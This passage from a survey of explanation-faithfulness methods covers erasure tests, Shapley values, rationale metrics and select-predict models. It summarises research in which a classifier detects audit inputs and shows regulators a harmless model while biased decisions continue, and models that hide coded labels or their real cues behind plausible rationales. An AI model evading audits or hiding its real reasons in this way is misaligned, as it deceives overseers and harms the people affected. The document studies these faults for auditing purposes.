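where the brackets again show whether each word is present. The full question scores 0.95, and Shapley averaging gives each word 0.45, just as for the lookup machine and the two-step machine. But erasing "Dallas" lowers the adding machine's score to 0.50 instead of 0.05. The individual results rule out the adding machine, although the Shapley values don't.

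*Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (2022) treats the results of erasure as a function of on-off switches, with one switch for each part of the input. For the lookup machine and the two-step machine, that function is

*s* = 0.05 + 0.90[Dallas][capital]

A reviewer learns more from this formula than from a list of words. The machine needs both words, so it can't be answering from "Dallas" alone or adding up separate contributions. But the formula is the same for both machines, because a single lookup and a chain of two lookups need the same two words.

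Interactions between words can also be misleading. The complaint classifier in the previous section only added its weights, but erasing "angry" changed the probability more once "refund" was gone. The words seem to interact only because the classifier turns the sum into a probability, and the interaction disappears when the effects are measured in log-odds. A reviewer would need to know which scale the classifier uses for its sum before drawing a conclusion about its steps.

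The question about Dallas has nine words, so there are 512 ways to keep or erase them. None of these produces a question about another city, which can be better evidence of how a machine works. Suppose a machine answers Houston when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, El Paso or Lubbock, and also when asked for the capital of Texas. If the machine works in two steps, one wrong entry for Texas would explain all four mistakes. A lookup machine could make the same mistakes if someone filled its table from a faulty source, so the pattern doesn't prove that the machine works in two steps, but it does make that more likely. A reviewer can find this pattern without looking inside the machine.

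### Does it matter if the outputs agree?

If two models give the same output for every possible input, people who only use them will never notice a difference, so one could ask why a difference in process matters. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent if they also do it with the same algorithm and functional architecture. Weak equivalence is enough if the only requirement is that a system names the right capital.

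The predictive standard in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* supports this view. The paper argues that explanations help people mainly by showing them how a model behaves around a given input. Suppose someone says that the lookup machine finds the state and then the capital. If the machine's table is complete and correct, this explanation will predict every answer, so it would pass a predictive test even though it is false.

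Nobody tests a real model on every possible input, so a reviewer can't rely on the argument that a false explanation is harmless when two machines always give the same answers and nobody will ever change them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models can agree in every evaluation and differ arbitrarily elsewhere. If the lookup machine's table covers only large cities, it will fail on Marfa, a small town in west Texas, while the two-step machine needs only the fact that Marfa is in Texas. A reviewer who erases words from the question about Dallas would get no warning of this failure.

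Real models also diverge in this way. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* discusses Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Its predictions stop matching people's behavior when researchers slightly reword a task in a way that changes the task's meaning for people but not for the model.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, give an example from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. In all three trials of each sum, GPT-3 gave the correct total of 9 things for 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but a total of 10 animals for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They conclude that it used different algorithms for the two sums. The outputs don't quite prove this, since a single procedure could be sensitive to the kind of object. Either way, a reviewer who had tested only stationery would have been wrong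 to conclude that the model had a general method for adding. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that signs like these become subtle or disappear in larger models.

### Identical outputs that come apart after a change

Kumar and colleagues' main experiment compares two networks whose outputs are effectively identical on every input. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so a single picture shows everything the network can do. The first network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the parents of the next generation. The researchers trained the second network, which has the same design, to match the first network's colour at every pixel. Because their outputs match, replacing a coordinate with a fixed value would have the same effect on both.

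The networks are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network shows no symmetry until its final layer. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing any weight in the trained network only distorts the picture.

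These are tiny networks that each draw one picture, and Kumar and colleagues offer the comparison with large language models as a hypothesis. They also chose which weight changes to illustrate, although they published all the others. But the experiment does show that models with the same outputs can differ internally in ways that matter once someone changes them, and companies retrain and update their models regularly.

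The question about the Dallas machines also applies to language models. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) says it is unclear whether these models split a question into steps or store the combined relation, although the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports experiments that found a representation of the intermediate fact inside some models. Being able to recall the separate facts doesn't guarantee the combined answer. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with written reasoning turned off, on questions that require two remembered facts. They answered only 37% to 64% correctly, although they could recall every fact separately.

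Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, ran a test similar to changing the capital of Texas. They edited facts in two language models, GPT-J and LLaMA-2, then asked questions that combined separate facts, each in three different wordings. For example, if a model is edited to say that France instead of Japan will host the next Olympics, its answer for the host continent should change from Asia to Europe. In 15% to 24% of cases, depending on the model and the editing method, the edited model got every separate fact right but still gave the old answer to at least one wording of the combined question.

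Ju and colleagues attribute these failures to direct links the models learned in training, much like the lookup machine's entry for Dallas. "Fanta" and "Atlanta" appear together in Wikipedia more than 25,000 times, so a model could learn where Fanta's manufacturer has its headquarters without using the manufacturer's name. The old answers tended to persist where the two names appeared together more often, which supports this explanation.

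But an old answer doesn't prove that the model used a direct link. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) taught three language models new facts by fine-tuning (further training). The models could then state the new facts 97% to 100% of the time. When a question required a new fact as an intermediate step, they answered about 30% correctly, compared with just over half for the same questions with the original facts. Shi found that fine-tuning had taught the models to state the new fact without changing the internal representation that the next step uses. A model that works in two steps can therefore keep giving its old answer, because the second step still receives the old intermediate fact.

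A new answer can be misleading too. When the edited fact comes last in the chain, as the capital of Texas does, the right answer is the word the model was just trained to say. In Shi's tests, models with ordinary fine-tuning answered 81% to 89% of such questions correctly, but some of those answers may show only that training made the new word more likely. In the invented machines, the engineer can change one entry without affecting the rest, so the update reveals how each machine works. Fine-tuning a real model is much less precise, and neither an old answer nor a new one is enough to show whether the model worked out the intermediate fact.

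## Do erasure tests reliably show even what mattered?

The argument so far assumes that erasure finds the parts of the input a model depends on, even if it can't show what the model does with them. There is good evidence that it often finds them. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) used leave-one-out to rank the words in a large collection of sentences and phrases from film reviews. Deleting the top-ranked tenth of the words from each text and training new classifiers on what remained lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6%, while deleting a random tenth lowered it only to 89.2%.

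That result is an average over many texts, but a reviewer often has to explain a single disputed decision. In a single case, erasure can miss a word that the model uses or make a meaningless fragment look like a good explanation.

### Redundant and interacting words

Suppose a classifier's score for the label "negative" is 0.95 if a film review contains "dull", "tedious" or both, and 0.05 if it contains neither. One review contains both words. Erasing either word alone leaves the score at 0.95 because the other is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives both words an importance of zero, the same as "the". Erasing them together lowers the score by 0.90.

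Comprehensiveness has the same weakness. The rationale "dull" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0, no better than an irrelevant word's. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives a real example, a Wikipedia comment containing two insults, only one of which the annotators had highlighted. The model made the same prediction from the highlighted words alone, but removing them lowered the score by just 0.001 because the other insult remained.

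*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) correctly notes that a rationale with this pattern of scores isn't necessary for the prediction, since the model could have reached the same label from other cues. But the paper also treats the pattern as a sign of tidy summaries that don't reflect the cues the model used. This doesn't follow, because "dull" has the same pattern and the classifier does respond to it.

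Methods that erase several words at once can do better. Martens and Provost searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. Here, that search would return "dull" and "tedious" together. Shapley averaging gives each word 0.45, because whichever word comes first adds 0.90 and the other adds nothing. However, "Dallas" and "capital" also got 0.45 each in the example of the two machines, where the answer needed both words. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether either word alone is enough or both are needed.

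One score per word can be even more misleading when one word reverses the effect of another. Here is an invented classifier's score for "negative" on a review that calls a film "not good":

| Words present | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| "good" only | 0.10 |
| "not" only | 0.50 |
| "not" and "good" | 0.90 |

Adding "good" first lowers the score by 0.40, while adding it after "not" raises the score by 0.40. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is zero. A reader would conclude that the classifier ignores "good", although adding the word always changes the score by 0.40.

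*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) reports interactions like this in a model that answers questions about a paragraph. For the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks?", leave-one-out ranked "advertisement" as the most important word and "QuickBooks" as the least important. But after the researchers deleted "QuickBooks", "advertisement" became the least important word.

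To tell redundant words from words that depend on each other, Carton and colleagues propose dropping random words from a rationale and measuring how quickly its scores get worse. If the rationale is "dull, tedious", dropping one word leaves sufficiency perfect but reduces comprehensiveness from 0.90 to 0. If it is "Dallas, capital", dropping one word ruins sufficiency but leaves comprehensiveness at 0.90. They applied this test to passages that people had highlighted in six datasets. The highlights in film reviews and Wikipedia comments were mostly redundant, so the problem with "dull" and "tedious" is probably common in ordinary text classification. The words tended to depend on each other more in tasks where the model had to compare a text with a question or claim.

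A reviewer can also look for redundancy by erasing words in pairs. This is practical for a short message, but a text of 500 words has 124,750 pairs. The test would also miss the redundancy in a review with three synonyms for "dull", because erasing any two leaves the third.

### Inputs reduced to a word or two

Feng and colleagues also deleted the least important word from an input, then the least important of the remaining words, and so on for as long as the model gave the same answer. They explored several deletion orders at once to find the shortest possible inputs. One example used a paragraph about how John Jacob Astor IV had invested $100,000 for Tesla to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spent the money on his Colorado Springs experiments. The model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to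 "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

This was common. The average length after reduction was 2.3 words for questions about paragraphs and for questions about images, and 1.5 for a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. People, unlike the model, could not manage with the reduced inputs. On 200 examples per task, their score fell from 81 to 32 on the paragraph questions and from 76 to 41 on the image questions. When Feng and colleagues showed people a reduced input beside one shortened at random, they had little preference between the two.

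The model's answer to "did" alone is poor evidence that "did" was what mattered in the full question, even though "did" is an excellent rationale by the usual measure, sufficiency. This is the model's confidence on the full question minus its confidence on the rationale alone, and lower is better. For "did", it is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. Feng and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence. Training on real questions does not teach a network to be less certain about fragments, so its confidence can stay high after the useful words are removed.

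Some of these strange results reveal a fault in the model. Another paragraph described where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised before the Super Bowl. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the word "Broncos" had the lowest importance score. The model gave the right answer without it, even though the question no longer named the team. Here the low score is accurate, and a reviewer should worry about the model instead of the method. The "did" result is harder to interpret because it comes after many deletions, and nobody would send the model such a question.

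Feng and colleagues tried to correct the overconfidence by training the models further, rewarding them for being uncertain about the reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed. The average length of reduced questions about a paragraph rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, but the average length of reduced sentences in the sentence-pair task rose only from 1.5 to 2.2.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the choice of replacement

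A score can also fall because the altered input is unlike the model's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier was right 76.7% of the time on ordinary photographs, but only 0.5% of the time after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still in the remaining pixels, and the original network failed mainly because the damaged photographs were unfamiliar.

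Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument needs a further step. For one trained model, replacing part of the input clearly caused the drop in score. They object that the size of the drop depends on things nobody expects an explanation to reflect. Suppose someone trains a classifier on single words and then explains its decisions by replacing each word with a mask symbol. Each word's importance is then its score minus the mask's score. The classifier never saw a mask in training, so its response to one depends largely on its design and its random starting weights, but people reading the explanation expect to learn what the model picked up from its data.

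How much accuracy falls also depends on what replaces the removed words. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of two language models on each of two tasks, removed the same random words in five ways, and measured accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they used mask symbols or stopped the model from attending to the removed words. Replacing the words' vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than mask symbols did. Averaging over plausible substitutes, which Covert and colleagues prefer in theory, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues attribute these gaps to differences in how unfamiliar the inputs are to the model. This seems less certain for plausible substitutes, since a fluent but wrong word could mislead the model without being unfamiliar to it.

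Pham and colleagues tested plausible substitutes more directly. Kim and colleagues had reported in 2020 that leave-one-out improves when it averages over replacements for each erased word, supplied by BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Pham and colleagues reproduced that result, but only when the test also used BERT to replace words. When the test deleted words instead, plain deletion scored better. They then compared the two methods on measures that don't favour either kind of erasure and found no evidence that natural replacements were better. New classifiers trained without the top-ranked words had similar accuracy for both methods, and the one significant difference favoured plain deletion. Plain deletion also agreed better with human highlights on all three datasets.

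Pham and colleagues give two reasons. First, deleting a single word lowered accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, so there was little unfamiliarity to correct. Second, BERT often guesses the missing word. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", it gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. Averaging over its suggestions therefore puts "hot" back almost every time, so the word's importance is close to zero for any classifier. It stayed close to zero when they randomized the classifier's final layer. This score could be defended because "hot" adds little information once a reader has seen "air balloons", but it would be the same for a classifier that looks for the word "hot".

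Natural replacements helped more when many words were missing. LIME erases about half of the words in each copy of a text, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Filling the gaps with BERT's suggestions improved LIME's results slightly but consistently in the tests that trained new classifiers, though it did not improve LIME's agreement with human highlights. Plain deletion is therefore reasonable for a reviewer who erases one or two words, but someone who erases half a document has more reason to check whether a different replacement gives the same result.

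### Models built to pass the test

Unfamiliar inputs also make it possible to cheat. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagine a company that wants to use a biased classifier for decisions such as bail or credit. A regulator can submit inputs and see outputs, and uses LIME or SHAP to check what the classifier depends on. The company wraps the classifier in a larger system with three parts:

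- A biased classifier, which in one experiment predicted whether a defendant was high-risk from race alone.
- A harmless classifier, which used a made-up feature unrelated to race.
- A detector, trained to distinguish real records from the altered copies that LIME or SHAP produces.

The system sends real records to the biased classifier and altered copies to the harmless one. The explanation is therefore based almost entirely on the harmless classifier's outputs, even though the decisions about real people come from the biased one.

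Slack and colleagues tried this on records of Florida defendants, crime statistics for US communities, and German credit data. When the system included one harmless feature, LIME almost always ranked that feature first and gave no special weight to the feature that determined the real decisions. In one explanation, the weight on race went from −0.42 to 0. SHAP was harder to fool, and the systems built to fool it did not always reproduce the biased decisions on real records, but the attack still worked in most cases.

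The attack works only if the detector can recognize the altered records, and systems designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. If a reviewer changes only the race in a real defendant's record, the result may look real enough for the detector to pass it to the biased classifier. Most developers are not trying to deceive anyone, but when a supplier has a reason to hide what its model depends on, a reassuring result from a well-known erasure method is weak evidence, because the supplier can prepare for that method in advance.

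### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are also erasure experiments, so these problems affect them too. They also depend on what the model predicts when it has no evidence. Carton and colleagues studied a classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Annotators highlighted the attacks, so they highlighted nothing in harmless comments such as "makes sense . have a good one ." The classifier also predicts "no attack" for an empty input, so keeping only the empty rationale lowers the score by just 0.029, and the rationale looks almost perfectly sufficient.

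Their remedy is to compare each drop with the drop from erasing everything. In the complaint example, erasing the whole message lowers the score by 0.684. Keeping only "refund" lowers it by 0.072, so that word preserves 1 − 0.072/0.684, or about 90%, of what the message contributes. By the same calculation, an empty rationale always preserves 0%. The correction works poorly when the full input and the empty input get nearly the same score, because the divisor is then close to zero.

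Even with a suitable baseline, which explanation of a decision scores best can depend on the measure. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity evaluates attributions by treating each importance score as a prediction of how far the model's score will fall when that part of the input is erased, then averaging the squared errors.

In their example, an input has four features, here called A, B, C and D, and the model's score is 20. (Dividing everything by 20 would turn the scores into probabilities.) Erasing A alone lowers the score by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. Three attributions compete, and the two highest-scoring features of each serve as its rationale:

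| Scores for A, B, C, D | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure has a different winner. The top attribution predicts every single erasure exactly, so its infidelity is 0. But with only A and B present, the model's score is 1, so this pair has the worst sufficiency. Erasing C and D leaves the same input, so C and D have the best comprehensiveness.

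Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to differences in what people take an explanation to claim. A rationale can mean that the prediction depends on these features, or that these features are enough to support it. An attribution can be a prediction about erasures, a ranking, or only a way to select a few features. On this view, the tests measure different things, so collecting more data would not make them agree. People have to decide which claim they need for a particular use, and Shanklin and colleagues work through that decision for the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants.

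This explains the case of "dull" and "tedious" well. "Dull" would be enough for the decision, but the decision doesn't depend on it. Sufficiency tests the first claim and comprehensiveness the second, and both results are correct. But the explanation doesn't cover every disagreement. The two tests that Pham and colleagues compared both measure how far the score falls when the important words are gone, yet they gave opposite results because one deleted the words and the other replaced them. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether such a difference concerns the claim or only how it is measured. The safest practice for a reviewer is to write down the claim before choosing the measure, and then to try more than one kind of erasure.

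### Retraining, masked training and soft erasure

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called Remove and Retrain (ROAR) to separate the effect of missing information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. For every training and test input, ROAR removes the parts that a method ranks highest, then trains new models on the modified data and measures how far accuracy falls. Pham and colleagues used it in the film-review experiment described above. On photographs, Hooker and colleagues found that three common gradient-based methods did no better than a random ranking. Only two kinds of method, both of which combine many noisy estimates, clearly beat the random ranking. The study required training five networks on each of 540 modified datasets.

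ROAR has several other drawbacks:

- It tests new models instead of the one that needs explaining. If a method removes "dull" from every review, a new classifier can learn to use "tedious", and accuracy may not fall even if the original classifier used "dull". Hooker and colleagues recommend removing different amounts, because accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant parts are gone.
- The gaps can become cues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels.
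- It favours certain kinds of explanation. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps.
- It scores a method over a whole dataset, as Hase and colleagues note, so it can't show whether the explanation of one particular decision is right.

Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model on inputs with erased words, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. For each training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but accuracy on inputs with missing words rose by as much as 22.9 points. The choice of what to put in place of the erased words then made almost no difference.

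The training also made many explanations look worse. On a task with pairs of short sentences, a random search could find words that preserved all of an ordinary model's confidence, with a sufficiency of −1.5 points. For the specially trained models, the best it found was 15.4. Hase and colleagues explain that a search on an ordinary model is more likely to hit a strange fragment that pushes the confidence close to 0 or 1. The apparently perfect rationales were therefore at least partly a product of unfamiliar inputs, much like "did". The researchers warn against preferring ordinary models because those models' explanations score better.

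Feng and colleagues tried a correction that always rewards uncertainty about a reduced input. Hase and colleagues' training instead rewards the right label, so their models can stay confident when the remaining words do predict it. That seems better for finding shortcuts, since a reviewer would want to notice a single word that predicts the label in the data. But Hase and colleagues can't guarantee that the influence of random starting weights disappears completely. Their method also has to be part of training, so it can't be used to check a finished model from a supplier. Even if the supplier agrees to retrain, the explanations will describe the new model rather than the one being checked.

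Soft erasure changes the test instead of the model, and it uses all the importance scores rather than a short list of top words. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a paper on hate speech, uses soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that Zhao and Aletras introduced in 2023. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) explains a form of these measures for language models that generate text. The sufficiency test keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score, so a word with a score of 0.9 stays in about nine out of ten random copies. The comprehensiveness test removes each word with that same probability.

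Huang and Chan noticed that this rewards methods for giving high scores to everything. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while four gradient-based methods kept about 20. Random scores got 0.132 for soft sufficiency, where higher is better, and the four gradient-based methods got between 0.086 and 0.089. Random scores came second out of eight methods, behind only Huang and Chan's own method.

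Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same expected number of words. It raises each of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the new scores average a target π. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.01 average 0.41, but with α = 0.5 they become 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. The words' ranking by score stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* solves the same problem for ordinary erasure by removing an equal number of tokens for every type of explanation.

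After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models in the main comparison, but they still beat two or three of the eight other methods on comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan acknowledge that soft erasure doesn't remove the problem of unfamiliar inputs either. Each random copy still has whole words missing, and the test erases them by setting their vectors to zero, which was one of the more damaging replacements in the comparison by Hase and colleagues.

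Huang and Chan also found that the methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the words could be kept or removed. They can't tell whether the models need that much context or whether the methods rank the top words wrongly. A typical rationale contains far less than half of the text, so these results give little support to the few words a reviewer would see.

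## Does forcing a model to decide from its rationale close the gap?

Erasure tests are meant to find which words a trained model used. Select-predict models, such as the one Lei and colleagues trained on beer reviews, settle part of that question in advance, because a selector picks a few words and a predictor receives only those words.

### Training a selector and a predictor

The selector usually has to learn without examples of good rationales. Lei and colleagues, whose design later papers call RNP, train both components together to minimise the expected value of

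cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ · (selected words) + λ₂ · (switches)

A switch is a place where the text changes from selected to unselected or back. In the experiments on beer reviews, the penalty for each switch, λ₂, was twice the penalty for each selected word, λ₁. Selecting "angry" and "refund" from "angry customer wants refund" therefore adds 2λ₁ for the words and 4λ₁ for the two switches. Selecting "wants refund" adds only 4λ₁ in total, because it has one switch. The selector should prefer "angry" and "refund" only if they improve the prediction enough to outweigh the extra 2λ₁.

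Each word is either in or out, so the loss has no gradient that can be used to train the selector, and there are too many possible selections to try them all. RNP instead samples a few selections and makes those with lower loss more probable. Training this way can be unstable. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) reports that when RNP was trained on film-review sentences with five random seeds, its F1 ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. F1 measures classification performance, and a perfect score is 1.

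Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replace the yes-or-no choice with a gate for each word. Their system, HardKuma, sets each gate by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, stretching the range to, say, −0.1 to 1.1, and then setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Many gates therefore end up exactly open or exactly closed, but ordinary gradient training still works because the values in between change smoothly. Users can also set the share of words to keep. On sentences with five sentiment classes, HardKuma was right 45.8% of the time with about 40% of the words, compared with 42.2% for yes-or-no sampling and 47.4% for a model given every word.

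Jain and colleagues avoid joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use its attention or gradients to score each word.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring run of consecutive words, up to a fixed length.
3. Train a new classifier on those words alone.

The scores in the first step don't have to be faithful, because the rationale explains the new classifier instead of the old one. Using only 30% of the words in long film reviews, FRESH reached an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for the full text.

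### What the guarantee covers

The rationale in these models can leave out a cue that affects the label. The selector reads every word, so an unselected word can change which words it picks, and thereby the label. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the common claim that unselected input is guaranteed to contribute nothing to the prediction, which is true of the predictor but not of the whole system.

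The predictor's steps also remain hidden. A predictor that receives only "Dallas" and "capital" could still be either the lookup machine or the two-step machine. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they can't readily say why FRESH selected a particular rationale and don't clearly understand how the predictor uses it.

### Labels coded in the selection

A selector that reads the full text can predict the label and encode it in the words it selects. For example, it could select words near the beginning of a positive review and near the end of a negative one, so the predictor would need only their positions. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, a rationale that carries information in a form its readers would not expect. The selector could also pick commas for one class and full stops for another, or signal a default class by leaving out telling words. The training objective doesn't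 prevent this, since a coded label allows accurate predictions from short selections.

To see whether such information was present, Jacovi and Goldberg trained separate classifiers to predict each system's decisions without reading the selected words. One classifier received only the pattern of selected positions. Another received only counts of punctuation marks and capital letters in the selection, plus its length. On AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories, these classifiers were right this often:

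| System | From positions alone | From character counts and length |
|---|---|---|
| RNP | 41.4% | 46.8% |
| HardKuma | 42.4% | 47.7% |
| FRESH | 35.4% | 43.3% |
| Comparison | 25% (chance) | 41.4% (same counts from the full text) |

The positions therefore contain information about the decision. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, the test doesn't prove that the predictor uses this information, only that there is no guarantee it doesn't. The positions could also help predict the category if the selector simply picks relevant words and those words tend to come later in sports stories than in business stories. The comparison for the character counts is stricter, and there the selection improves on prediction from the full text by only 2 to 6 points. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, RNP's positions predicted its decisions no better than chance.

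FRESH's result shows that training the two classifiers separately doesn't entirely remove the problem. They can't adapt to each other, but the word scores come from a classifier that has already learned the task, so the selections may differ by label in ways the new classifier can learn.

*Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025) tested more directly whether the predictor uses such codes. The task was to decide whether a Wikipedia passage supports or refutes a claim, which is nearly impossible without the claim. A model trained on the passages alone was right only 53% of the time. Holvoet then trained select-predict models with a penalty for selecting any of the claim. The best one selected none of it and still reached 82% accuracy. An ordinary classifier, trained on full texts and given the same rationales, scored 49%.

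The 49% is weak evidence by itself, because that classifier had learned from texts unlike these fragments. But the gap between 53% and 82% is hard to explain unless the selector, which had read the claim, passed on information through the words it chose from the passage. For one claim that the model correctly marked as supported, six of the rationale's ten words were "papua". Holvoet could not find the code.

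The penalty pushed the models towards this behaviour, but some models behaved similarly without it, selecting only 2% to 4% of the claim and being right about 85% of the time. As a remedy, Holvoet also tried training the predictor to agree with an ordinary classifier that receives the same rationale. When the models selected a tenth of the text, the average gap in accuracy between the two fell from 21 points to 8. This improvement is not surprising, because the training directly rewards a smaller gap, but the rationales also agreed better with human ones. The main experiments used one architecture and one dataset, and the effects on a second dataset were weaker.

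### A selector that has already decided

A rationale can mislead even if its words mean what they seem to mean. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A select-predict model wrongly labels it negative. In the model's training data, "Iran" is a more reliable sign of a negative review than "disappointed", because people also write "not disappointed". The selector has learned to imitate human rationales, and people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so it chooses the negative label because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor as the rationale.

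The predictor can be accurate when it relies on that word. Suppose that "disappointed" appears in 100 negative reviews and 80 positive ones. If the predictor always received the word, the answer "negative" would be right 56% of the time. Now suppose that the selector passes it on only after classifying the review as negative, which happens in 90 of the negative reviews and 5 of the positive ones. When the predictor receives the word, the same answer is now right 95% of the time. "Disappointed" has become a strong signal because of the selector's decision, which the rationale doesn't show.

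Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. A very short rationale can be a sign of one. In another of their examples, a long review of a book holder includes praise for its strength and complaints about its price and loose clamps. If the selector passes only the word "nice" to the predictor, it must have already weighed the praise against the complaints, leaving the predictor nothing to decide.

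Ordinary erasure works better than the built-in rationale here. In the example, changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the label to positive, so a reviewer who ran the whole system on the edited review would find the cue that the rationale hides.

### The cost in accuracy

Select-predict models also tend to make more mistakes than models that read the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg compiled the increases in error from their own experiments and earlier papers. For HardKuma, the increases ranged from zero on one sentiment task to 199% on AG News, or about three times as many errors. FRESH's largest increase was 90%, which meant an F1 of 0.81 instead of 0.90.

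A model that has to discard most of the text may understandably lose some accuracy, but it doesn't always. Lei and colleagues used rationales to find similar questions on a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system, where people often include irrelevant details. Rationales with about 12% of the words scored 54.6 on a measure of search quality, against 53.0 for the full body of the question. Where there is a loss, an organisation has to choose between a less accurate system and a more accurate one that the rationales don't describe.

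### What should the selector learn to find?

Researchers have known since at least 2019 that a selector and a predictor can settle on meaningless patterns, a problem called degeneration. Jain and colleagues found that RNP and HardKuma both tended to select either the whole text or nothing. The team had to impose a length limit to compare them with FRESH.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* argues that this can happen even if the data contain no shortcuts. A full stop carries no information about a beer's appearance. But if the selector by chance picks full stops more often from positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat them as a positive sign, which rewards the selector for picking more of them. In one example, which Liu and colleagues admit they cherry-picked, RNP labelled a beer's appearance positive with "." as the entire rationale.

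They also trained a selector to pick a tenth of each review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while a predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same fragments. They conclude that the first predictor was using trivial patterns. But its accuracy didn't carry over well to new reviews, so it may have mostly memorised the training set.

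The remedy adds an attacker, a component that learns to pick fragments that make the predictor give the wrong label. The predictor is then trained to favor neither label when given those fragments. The attacker succeeded very often against ordinary RNP, but only about half the time after this training. Some attacks may have used genuine evidence, since a positive review can contain a complaint. The success rate therefore doesn't measure only the effect of meaningless patterns.

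The selector can also stop searching too early. Liu, Deng and colleagues tracked RNP's selections during training in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information* (2025). After about 100 passes through the data, only about two words per review changed from one training step to the next. The predictor kept improving on its training data but not on other reviews. It sometimes did worse with passages people had highlighted than with the selector's choices, because it had learned to judge only a narrow range of selections. Randomly swapping some selected words for unselected ones during training raised agreement with human highlights from 51.2 to 59.9 out of 100 on reviews of how beers feel in the mouth.

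In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) question the goal most selectors are trained on, which is to pick words that carry as much information as possible about the label. In "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", either half is enough to predict a positive label. Adding the other half barely improves the prediction, so training does little to make the selector include both. Liu, Deng and colleagues propose selecting the words that produce the largest internal vectors in the network, because they expect features it has learned to produce large vectors and unfamiliar ones to produce vectors close to zero. This could find redundant cues that a prediction-based goal misses. But a large vector shows only that the network responds strongly to some words, not what it does with that response in later steps.

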